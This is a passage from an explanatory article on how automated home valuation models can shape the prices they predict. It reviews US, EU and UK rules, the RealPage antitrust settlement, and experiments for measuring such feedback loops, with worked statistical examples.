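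The agencies warned that if issuers misvalue homes, originators may respond by making more loans on misvalued homes, but they didn't extend this reasoning to sale prices. One commenter asked for guidance on testing and on whether AVMs should use pricing information at all. A response could naturally have discussed the asking price, but the agencies issued no new guidance with the rule.

A lender could still treat a model's influence on prices as part of the first requirement, since it can hardly have high confidence in an estimate if the test of it is biased. The rule allows this but doesn't clearly require it. The ban on data manipulation fits less well, because buyers who respond to an estimate aren't tampering with data.

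### Weaker guidance and a push for fewer appraisals

The rule seems unchanged after its first year. The eCFR's *Quality control standards*, the government's online copy of the credit union version, still contained the requirements in June 2026. No agency appears to have announced an enforcement case under the rule by early December.

The guidance related to the rule has changed much more than the rule itself. The agencies had justified the rule's lack of detail partly by pointing to existing guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The main guidance document dated from 2011, and three of the six agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

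The new version still covers model testing, monitoring and comparison with actual outcomes. But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The AVM rule still binds lenders of every size, but small banks now have less official guidance on what makes a good test than they had when the agencies wrote the rule.

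The new guidance also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents. It still covers ordinary AVMs, because they use statistical methods to produce estimates. If a lender asked a chatbot to value a home for a mortgage, the AVM rule would presumably apply, since it covers any computerized model, but the model risk guidance wouldn't. The agencies say they will ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. They are also revising their guidance on outside suppliers, which matters to lenders that buy their AVMs. In November they extended the comment period for the draft, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

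The Trump administration wants lenders to use more automated valuation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026) quotes a March executive order as telling regulators to "consider" expanding alternative valuation models and reducing appraisal requirements for low-risk loans where the law allows. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order more strongly, as directing regulators to make these changes.

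Three banking associations responded in August with requests that ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026) summarises. They want to raise the limit for loans without an appraisal from $400,000 to $625,000 and increase it every year. They also want banks to be able to use automated tools as their primary check on collateral without asking their regulator first, and the older appraisal guidelines to be made consistent with the new model risk guidance. Dodd Frank Update (2026) reported that in May financial industry groups had also urged the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to speed up its changes to property valuation.

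The appraisers' associations oppose a higher limit, which they say would be $650,000. They want regulators to study what happened after the 2019 increase before approving another. This is a reasonable request, though appraisers would also lose work if the limit rose. The associations argue that automated models do badly on rural, unusual or newly built homes, which is consistent with iBuyers' selective purchases. They also argue that appraisals provide an independent check, but Eriksen and colleagues' study of foreclosed homes showed that this argument is weaker when the appraiser knows the contract price.

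A higher limit would also make shared errors more important. An AVM may undervalue a whole street and reduce what every buyer there can borrow, whereas two appraisers can make different mistakes about neighbouring homes. The agencies noted that a biased model could do widespread harm because it values so many homes.

Enforcement of the fifth requirement has probably weakened too. The requirement refers only to "applicable" discrimination law, so its force depends on how regulators interpret that law. In July 2025 the Comptroller's office told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that a model is most likely to cause when it doesn't use race as an input. In the opinion article *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever*, Goldstein and Squires (2026) criticised the repeal of requirements to collect appraisal data and argued that a new housing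 law offers a chance to collect the data again. Without such data, outsiders will find it harder to check whether AVMs are fairer than the appraisers they replace.

### The AI Act's provision on feedback loops

European law addresses feedback more directly. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)". They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

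Home valuation isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The closest entry covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores. An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates what a home would sell for, not whether its owner will repay a loan, so an AVM on its own almost certainly falls outside this entry. The same is true of a website's estimate and an iBuyer's purchase model.

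If a lender built an AVM into an AI system that decides whether a person is creditworthy, however, the whole system would be high-risk. If the system approved more loans in places where its own valuations had risen, and those loans helped to raise prices there, its developer would have to consider the feedback. A lender could probably avoid this duty by keeping the valuation and the credit score in separate systems, although the effect on prices would be the same.

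It is also unclear when a model "continues to learn". A system that adjusts itself after every sale clearly does. A company that retrains its model each month and releases the result as a new version could argue that no single version learns after release. The feedback works the same way in both cases, so this reading would exclude much of what the provision seems meant to cover.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for the listed high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027.

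### European banks and British surveyors

Banking law affects European valuation models more in practice than the AI Act does. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending require a qualified, independent valuer to value the home for a new mortgage, normally after visiting it. In a well-developed housing market, the valuer can work from a desk with support from a statistical model, but remains responsible for the result. The model therefore has a smaller role than in an American loan with an appraisal waiver.

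Banks have more freedom to use models after making the loan, when they monitor and update home values. The guidelines require the models to be specific to the type of property and its location, use recent and representative data, and be tested regularly against transaction prices. These requirements are more detailed than the American rule, but they have the same weakness if published estimates have influenced those prices.

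The EU's capital rules, which determine how much of their own money banks must put behind their loans, offer better protection. Since January 2025, they have required banks to value homes cautiously and exclude expected price rises. When a bank revalues a home, the new value generally can't exceed the home's average value over the past six years or its value when the bank made the loan, whichever is higher.

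Suppose a model values a home at €400,000 for five years and at €480,000 in the sixth, because feedback has raised prices nearby. The six-year average is about €413,300, so the bank can count only €13,300 of the €80,000 increase. Legislators presumably designed the limit for housing booms rather than AVMs, but it works whatever caused the increase. It can't remove an error that lasts all six years, and it affects the bank's capital rather than what a buyer agrees to pay.

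The United Kingdom is outside the EU, but its surveyors have their own professional rules on AI. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value homes for many British lenders, introduced a standard called *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* in March 2026. When AI has a material effect on their work, surveyors must tell clients before using it and record in writing whether they consider its output reliable. Firms must also keep a register of risks such as bias and incorrect outputs.

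The International Valuation Standards, which RICS valuers also follow, are stricter about models used alone. Since January 2025 they have stated that a model can produce a compliant valuation only if a valuer applies professional judgement. Neither set of standards binds a website that only publishes estimates.

A surveyor who inspects a house may notice a damp wall or a new kitchen that the model missed, but she is less likely to notice that the model has influenced local prices. She will usually check its estimate against recent sales nearby, and the buyers and sellers in those sales may have seen the estimates on British property websites such as Zoopla.

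## How to detect and limit a deployed model's effect on its own target

To find out whether a model's estimates influenced sale prices, a regulator or outside auditor needs to know what the homes would have sold for if people had seen different estimates, or none.

Ordinary sales records don't show how much a valuation model's estimates affect sale prices. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that a model normally gives the same estimate to any two homes with the same recorded features, so the estimate's effect on price can't be distinguished from the effect of the features.

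Suppose each extra bathroom adds $15,000 to sale prices. Buyers may value a bathroom at $15,000 and ignore the model's estimate. Or they may value it at $10,000 while the model adds $20,000 for it, and a pass-through of 0.5 brings the price to the midpoint. Both explanations fit every past sale equally well, so only a change to the model can distinguish them. If the next version adds $30,000 per bathroom, the price of a bathroom stays at $15,000 in the first case and rises to $20,000 in the second.

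### What existing data can show

Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors proved that nobody can separate the two explanations without further assumptions, and described situations in which the data reveal the effect.

In one of these, the estimates follow a more complicated pattern than people's own valuations. For example, buyers on their own might value homes at a steady $150 per square foot, while the model's estimates level off above 3,000 square feet. If sale prices level off at the same point, the estimates are the likely cause. A large neural network probably has many such patterns. But the method requires knowing how buyers would have valued the homes without the model. If they would have paid less for extra space in large houses anyway, prices would level off without the model's influence, and the analyst would wrongly blame the model.

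A model's effect is easier to measure where its output changes suddenly. Zillow, for example, withholds an estimate when its range is too wide. Homes just either side of that limit should be very similar, except that only those inside it have a visible estimate. If the company keeps the estimates it withheld, an overseer can check whether prices follow the visible estimates more closely than the withheld ones. This comparison needs no experiment, but it covers only homes that are hard to value, and people may rely on estimates more or less for those homes than for others.

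### Hiding estimates from a random group

Malik and Manzoor suggested a more direct test, which is to hide the estimates for randomly chosen homes while still calculating them. Comparing the errors for displayed and hidden homes gives the pass-through, a, because displaying an estimate multiplies its measured error by 1 − a. If the median error were 7.2% for displayed homes and 8% for hidden ones, a would be 1 − 7.2/8 = 0.1. Comparing average prices would reveal little, because overestimates raise prices and underestimates lower them.

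About 1,600 sales of homes with hidden estimates would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the pass-through is 0.1, judging by the spread of off-market errors in Zillow's May 2026 figures. The company would have to hide many more estimates than that because it can't know in advance which homes will sell. In the simulation by Fu and colleagues, about 2.6% of homes come up for sale each year, so getting 1,600 sales in a year would require hiding the estimates for about 62,000 homes.

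The test has to start before owners list their homes, since sellers seem to respond to the Zestimate more than buyers do. It also assumes that people read nothing into a missing estimate and don't look elsewhere for one. If Redfin still shows an estimate with similar errors, the prices of homes with hidden Zestimates will move towards Redfin's estimate, and the test will understate how much automated estimates as a whole affect prices. An overseer could avoid this by having several websites hide their estimates for the same homes.

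### Adding small random changes

In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013), Wager, Chamandy and colleagues proposed a gentler test and tried it on a model in a working search engine. They illustrate the problem with a model that picks out news-related search results, partly by how often people click on them. If the search engine features those results, they get more clicks, and the model becomes more confident that they are news.

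Switching the model off would reveal the effect, but other software may depend on the model. Researchers have instead added a small random number to each prediction and checked whether later predictions move with it. If they do, the model must be affecting its own data, because the random numbers have no other connection to later predictions. The method works even if nobody knows how the model affects its data.

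For home values, the test could work like this:

1. The company estimates that a home is worth $400,000.
2. It draws a random change of, say, +1.5% and displays $406,000.
3. It records both figures and waits for the home to sell.
4. It compares the random changes with the sale prices of all the homes in the test. If a 1% higher change goes with a 0.1% higher price, the pass-through is 0.1.

Wager and colleagues measured a prediction's effect on the model's next prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that this measurement alone can't show the effect on the outcome, so the test above uses sale prices. Later estimates are also worth tracking because they show how much of each change returns through retraining.

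The number of sales required depends on three quantities: the typical size of the random changes (s), the pass-through the test should detect (a), and how much sale prices vary for reasons the analyst can't explain (σ). The standard error of the measured pass-through is σ/(s√n) for n sales. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true pass-through has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

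n = (2.8 × σ / (a × s))².

Suppose the model's valuations are randomly changed by 2%, a tenth of each change passes through to the sale price, and unexplained variation in prices is 8%. Detecting the effect then takes (2.8 × 8 / 0.2)², or about 12,500 sales.

| Typical random change | Sales needed to detect a = 0.05 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.15 | a = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 201,000 | 50,200 | 22,300 | 2,000 |
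| 2% | 50,200 | 12,500 | 5,600 | 500 |
| 4% | 12,500 | 3,100 | 1,400 | 130 |

The 8% is the variation left after the analyst accounts for the original estimate and the home's features. Wager and colleagues proved that removing predictable variation this way makes the result correspondingly more precise. If the analyst ignored the features and prices varied by 50%, the same test would need 490,000 sales.

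The random changes could also show whether a rival website or a chatbot is using the Zestimate, because its estimates or answers would move with them. This test doesn't have to wait for sales, so it could take only days.

Small random changes to estimates mainly show how people respond to small errors, not large ones. An owner may accept an estimate that is 2% too high and dismiss one that is 20% too high. The test also covers only homes that sell. Chung found that owners with overestimates were more likely to withdraw their homes from the market, so an overseer should check whether the random changes affect the number of sales as well as the prices.

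### When neighbours affect each other

Both experiments measure the effect of changing one home's estimate while its neighbours' estimates stay the same, whereas a new model changes all the estimates at once. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that the two effects differ when people influence each other, as they do in housing, where one sale price influences the next.

The company could give every home in a neighbourhood the same random change. This captures more of the effect, but prices in a neighbourhood tend to move together, so each sale adds less information. With 20 sales per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.1 between the unexplained parts of their prices, the test would need 2.9 times as many sales, or about 36,000 instead of 12,500.

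### What the experiment would cost owners

A 2% change in the estimate for a $400,000 home is $8,000, which would move the sale price by $800 at a pass-through of 0.1. If the changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, prices would move up or down by about $640 on average. Across 12,500 sales, half the sellers would lose about $4 million in total, and buyers in the other half would overpay by about as much. At a pass-through of 0.5, each total would be about $20 million.

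Random changes of 2% would add little to the errors the estimates already contain, raising a typical error of 10% only to 10.2%. But owners would object to deliberate errors, and getting 12,500 sales would require altering the estimates for about 480,000 homes for a year, even if every listing led to a sale.

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes adding the random changes secretly. A website has to hide which estimates it altered, since people could otherwise correct for the changes, but it could announce that some estimates include random changes of a few percent. Because it records every change, it could also compensate the people who lost money once it knew the pass-through.

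A fairer design would be for the company to release a model update for a random half of homes and wait a year before releasing it for the rest. Every owner would then see an estimate the company was prepared to publish anyway. If the old and new estimates typically differ by 4%, this design is as informative as adding random changes of 2%, so it would also need about 12,500 sales. Fu and colleagues had to assume that tastes didn't change when Zillow updated its algorithm for everyone, but random assignment makes that assumption unnecessary. However, half the owners would get estimates from the old version for a year, which is harder to defend if the new one is much better.

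### Recording what people saw

Researchers can use past changes in a model to measure its effect only if someone kept the estimates that people saw at the time. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that companies should record predictions along with outcomes, and note that few public datasets include predictions. For a home, a useful record would contain every displayed estimate and its range, the dates, the model version, and whether the estimate was hidden. The number of views of each page would also help. A record of who viewed a page could reveal that an owner was thinking of selling, so the company shouldn't keep one without a good reason.

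With such a record and a measured pass-through, the company can remove the estimate's influence from a sale price before retraining:

price without the estimate = (sale price − a × displayed estimate) / (1 − a).

If a home had a displayed estimate of $480,000 and sold for $412,000, a pass-through of 0.15 implies that it would have sold for $400,000 without the displayed estimate. The correction depends on getting the pass-through right. Using 0.3 by mistake gives about $383,000, which is further from $400,000 than the uncorrected price. An overseer should therefore ask for the results at several plausible pass-through values.

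The record also improves tests of new models. A new model trained on sales that the old model's estimates influenced has learned part of that influence, which will change when the new model replaces the old one. For squared error, the extra error is a² times the average squared difference between the two models' estimates, where a is the pass-through, according to the formula by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. If the estimates typically differ by 10%, a model with a typical error of 8% in testing would have an error of 8.1% after release if the pass-through is 0.15, but 12% if it is 0.9.

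### Using sales the model didn't influence

A company could avoid the correction by training only on homes whose estimates it had hidden. For most home valuation, this would probably do more harm than good unless feedback were very strong, because the model would have far fewer sales to learn from. If the company hides 5% of estimates, it can use only one of 20 recent sales in a neighbourhood. With prices varying by 8%, the average of 20 sales has a typical error of 1.8%, compared with 8% for a single sale.

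Homes with hidden estimates are much more useful for testing. An overseer could require the company to publish one median error for homes with displayed estimates and another for homes with hidden ones. The second error would show owners how well the model predicts prices that it hasn't influenced, and the gap between the two gives the pass-through. The company could change the hidden group every year so that no owner goes without an estimate for long. Someone outside the company should choose the group, because the company could lower the second error and shrink the gap by hiding estimates for homes whose prices are easiest to predict.

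### RealPage and limits on training data

US antitrust enforcers have restricted which data a pricing model can learn from. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. By its own estimate, it has at least 80% of the American market for such software, according to the Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The government alleged that RealPage collected private data, including signed leases, from competing landlords every day and used it to recommend rents to those same landlords. Rents that the software had influenced would therefore become data for its next recommendations.

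RealPage agreed in November 2025 to settle the Department of Justice's antitrust lawsuit without admitting the allegations. It would pay no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains the main terms. "Private data" here means data the public can't readily access.

| Subject | Requirement |
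| --- | --- |
| Recommending a rent | The software can't use private data from properties with other owners, apart from two exceptions |
| Training the models | Other owners' private data must be at least 12 months old and not come from a lease still in effect |
| Other owners' private rents | RealPage may use them to train only the model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving a rent offer |
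| Location | Three existing models can't learn effects for areas smaller than a state, and other models trained on such data can't go below the national level |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set the limits within which the software accepts its own recommendations |
| Rejecting a recommendation | RealPage can't penalise or obstruct it |
| Oversight | A monitor with access to the code serves for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months |
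| Duration | Seven years, but the government can end the judgment after four |

One exception allows the use of data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area when a property has less than two years of records and its owner has nothing comparable. The other allows some data from market surveys that RealPage conducted up to September 30, 2024.

Most leases last 12 months, and only about 7% last longer, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The settlement therefore treats data as free of active leases if it comes from a copy of the database that is at least 16 months old.

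A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. A July filing by the Department of Justice (2026) describes the judgment as entered, so it is in force. In September, a group of states still argued that the federal deal did not end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate case brought by renters in Tennessee, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

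The government wrote these terms to restore competition between landlords, but they are less effective against feedback. A rent from 16 months ago may still reflect the software's recommendation at the time. Waiting longer to train on a price delays the loop without weakening it, and can make errors last longer. At a pass-through of 0.5, a 20% error needs five retrainings to fall below 1%. If each requires a 16-month wait for data, that takes more than six years.

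Recommended rents can feed back into the software faster through public data. The software may use advertised rents, so if one landlord advertises a recommended rent, the software can take it into account when it advises a competitor the next day. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project made a related objection that fixing prices with public data "is still price fixing" (quoted by Common Dreams). The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked the government to explain how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules.

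A later proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, is stricter. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it would bar Willow Bridge's own software from using any other company's private data, however old, for training or recommendations. It would also bar the software from combining pricing data from the different owners whose buildings Willow Bridge manages.

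RealPage's limits would work badly for home valuation. In a market where prices rise by 0.5% a month, a model trained only on 16-month-old sales would be about 8% behind, and a model that couldn't distinguish areas within a state would be nearly useless. A better rule would restrict the data that the estimate influences most. A company could exclude a home's asking price from estimates for neighbouring homes until that home's sale closes, and leave its own purchases out of the training data. The monitor's access to the code is worth copying unchanged, because an outsider can't otherwise check what data a model was trained on.

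### Hospitals, lenders and other AI systems

Housing has three advantages for an overseer, and other systems often lack at least one of them. Most states make sale prices public, so overseers can compare them with the model's estimates. Many independent buyers and sellers can disagree with the model, which keeps the pass-through from estimates to prices fairly low. Homes also sell slowly, which slows experiments but gives people time to notice a problem before many rounds of feedback have passed.

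*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a December 2025 survey, discusses hospital models that predict whether a patient will soon have to return. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of returning, follow-up calls reduce it to 18%, and the hospital calls everyone with a predicted risk above 25%. The first model predicts 30%, so the hospital calls these patients and 18% return. After retraining on this result, the model predicts 18%, so the hospital stops calling and 30% return. The next model predicts 30% again, and the cycle repeats.

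Recording the calls solves much of this problem, because the model can then predict a patient's risk both with and without a call. To measure how well the calls work, the hospital could compare patients just above and just below the 25% threshold. Random changes to the predictions would be hard to justify if they caused a high-risk patient to miss a call, though they might be acceptable when the hospital has too few nurses to call everyone.

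Predictions of death are more dangerous. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw treatment, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction, and no later test can show whether treatment would have worked. The safest approach is to measure the model's accuracy during a period when doctors can't see its predictions. This is similar to hiding home value estimates, and it assumes that patients and treatments don't change much before the model goes into use.

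A lender's prediction of high risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Lenders also have no repayment record for applicants they reject, and an iBuyer that learns only from the homes it bought has the same gap in its data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation makes it impractical to assign interest rates at random, so researchers may have to rely on thresholds and past model changes.

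Search engines and recommendation systems, at the other extreme, can collect 12,500 clicks very quickly, and a small change in ranking usually does users little harm, so their operators have much less excuse for skipping the experiment. But the feedback can also go through many rounds before anyone looks at the results. A chatbot's answers can end up in web pages that later models learn from. The hardest part of testing for this feedback is choosing an outcome to measure, because most answers have no equivalent of a sale price.

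### Which companies to oversee first

Experiments are expensive enough that an overseer would want to begin with the models that can move outcomes most. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in 2022, called performative power. It is the largest average change that a company could cause in people's data or behaviour by choosing among the actions open to it. In symbols,

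performative power = maximum over f of the average over u of distance(z(u), z_f(u)),

where f is an action, such as raising all estimates by 5%, u is a person, z(u) is that person's outcome now, and z_f(u) is what it would be after the action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that the measure could help antitrust investigators.

Suppose a website could raise or lower its estimates by 5% before people stopped trusting them. If half of all sellers use the estimates and the pass-through to sale prices is 0.15, the average sale price could move by 0.5 × 0.15 × 5%, or about 0.4%. On a $400,000 home, that is $1,500. Suppose also that rent software advises on 30% of a city's apartments and landlords adopt 80% of any change. The same 5% would move the average rent by 1.2%, even before other landlords responded. The software has about three times as much power as the website because landlords follow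 it more closely, even though it reaches a smaller share of its market.

Market share can be a poor substitute for measuring a model's influence on prices. RealPage's 80% is its share of pricing software sales and doesn't show how many rents the software influences. The experiments described above measure that influence. An overseer could start with a rough estimate from public data and require an experiment only if the estimate looks large.

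Performative power measures what a company could do, whether or not it wants to steer prices. It also counts a 1% change in rent and a 1% change in survival equally unless the analyst weights them differently. *When Predictions Shape Reality* proposes a matrix that combines the strength of a model's influence with the severity of the consequences. On that basis, a hospital model that affects a few hundred patients could deserve closer oversight than a website that slightly shifts a million house prices.

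The largest websites' valuation models probably have more performative power than lenders' models, because a lender's private estimate reaches only the people involved in one loan. The American rule nevertheless covers lenders and leaves out these websites.
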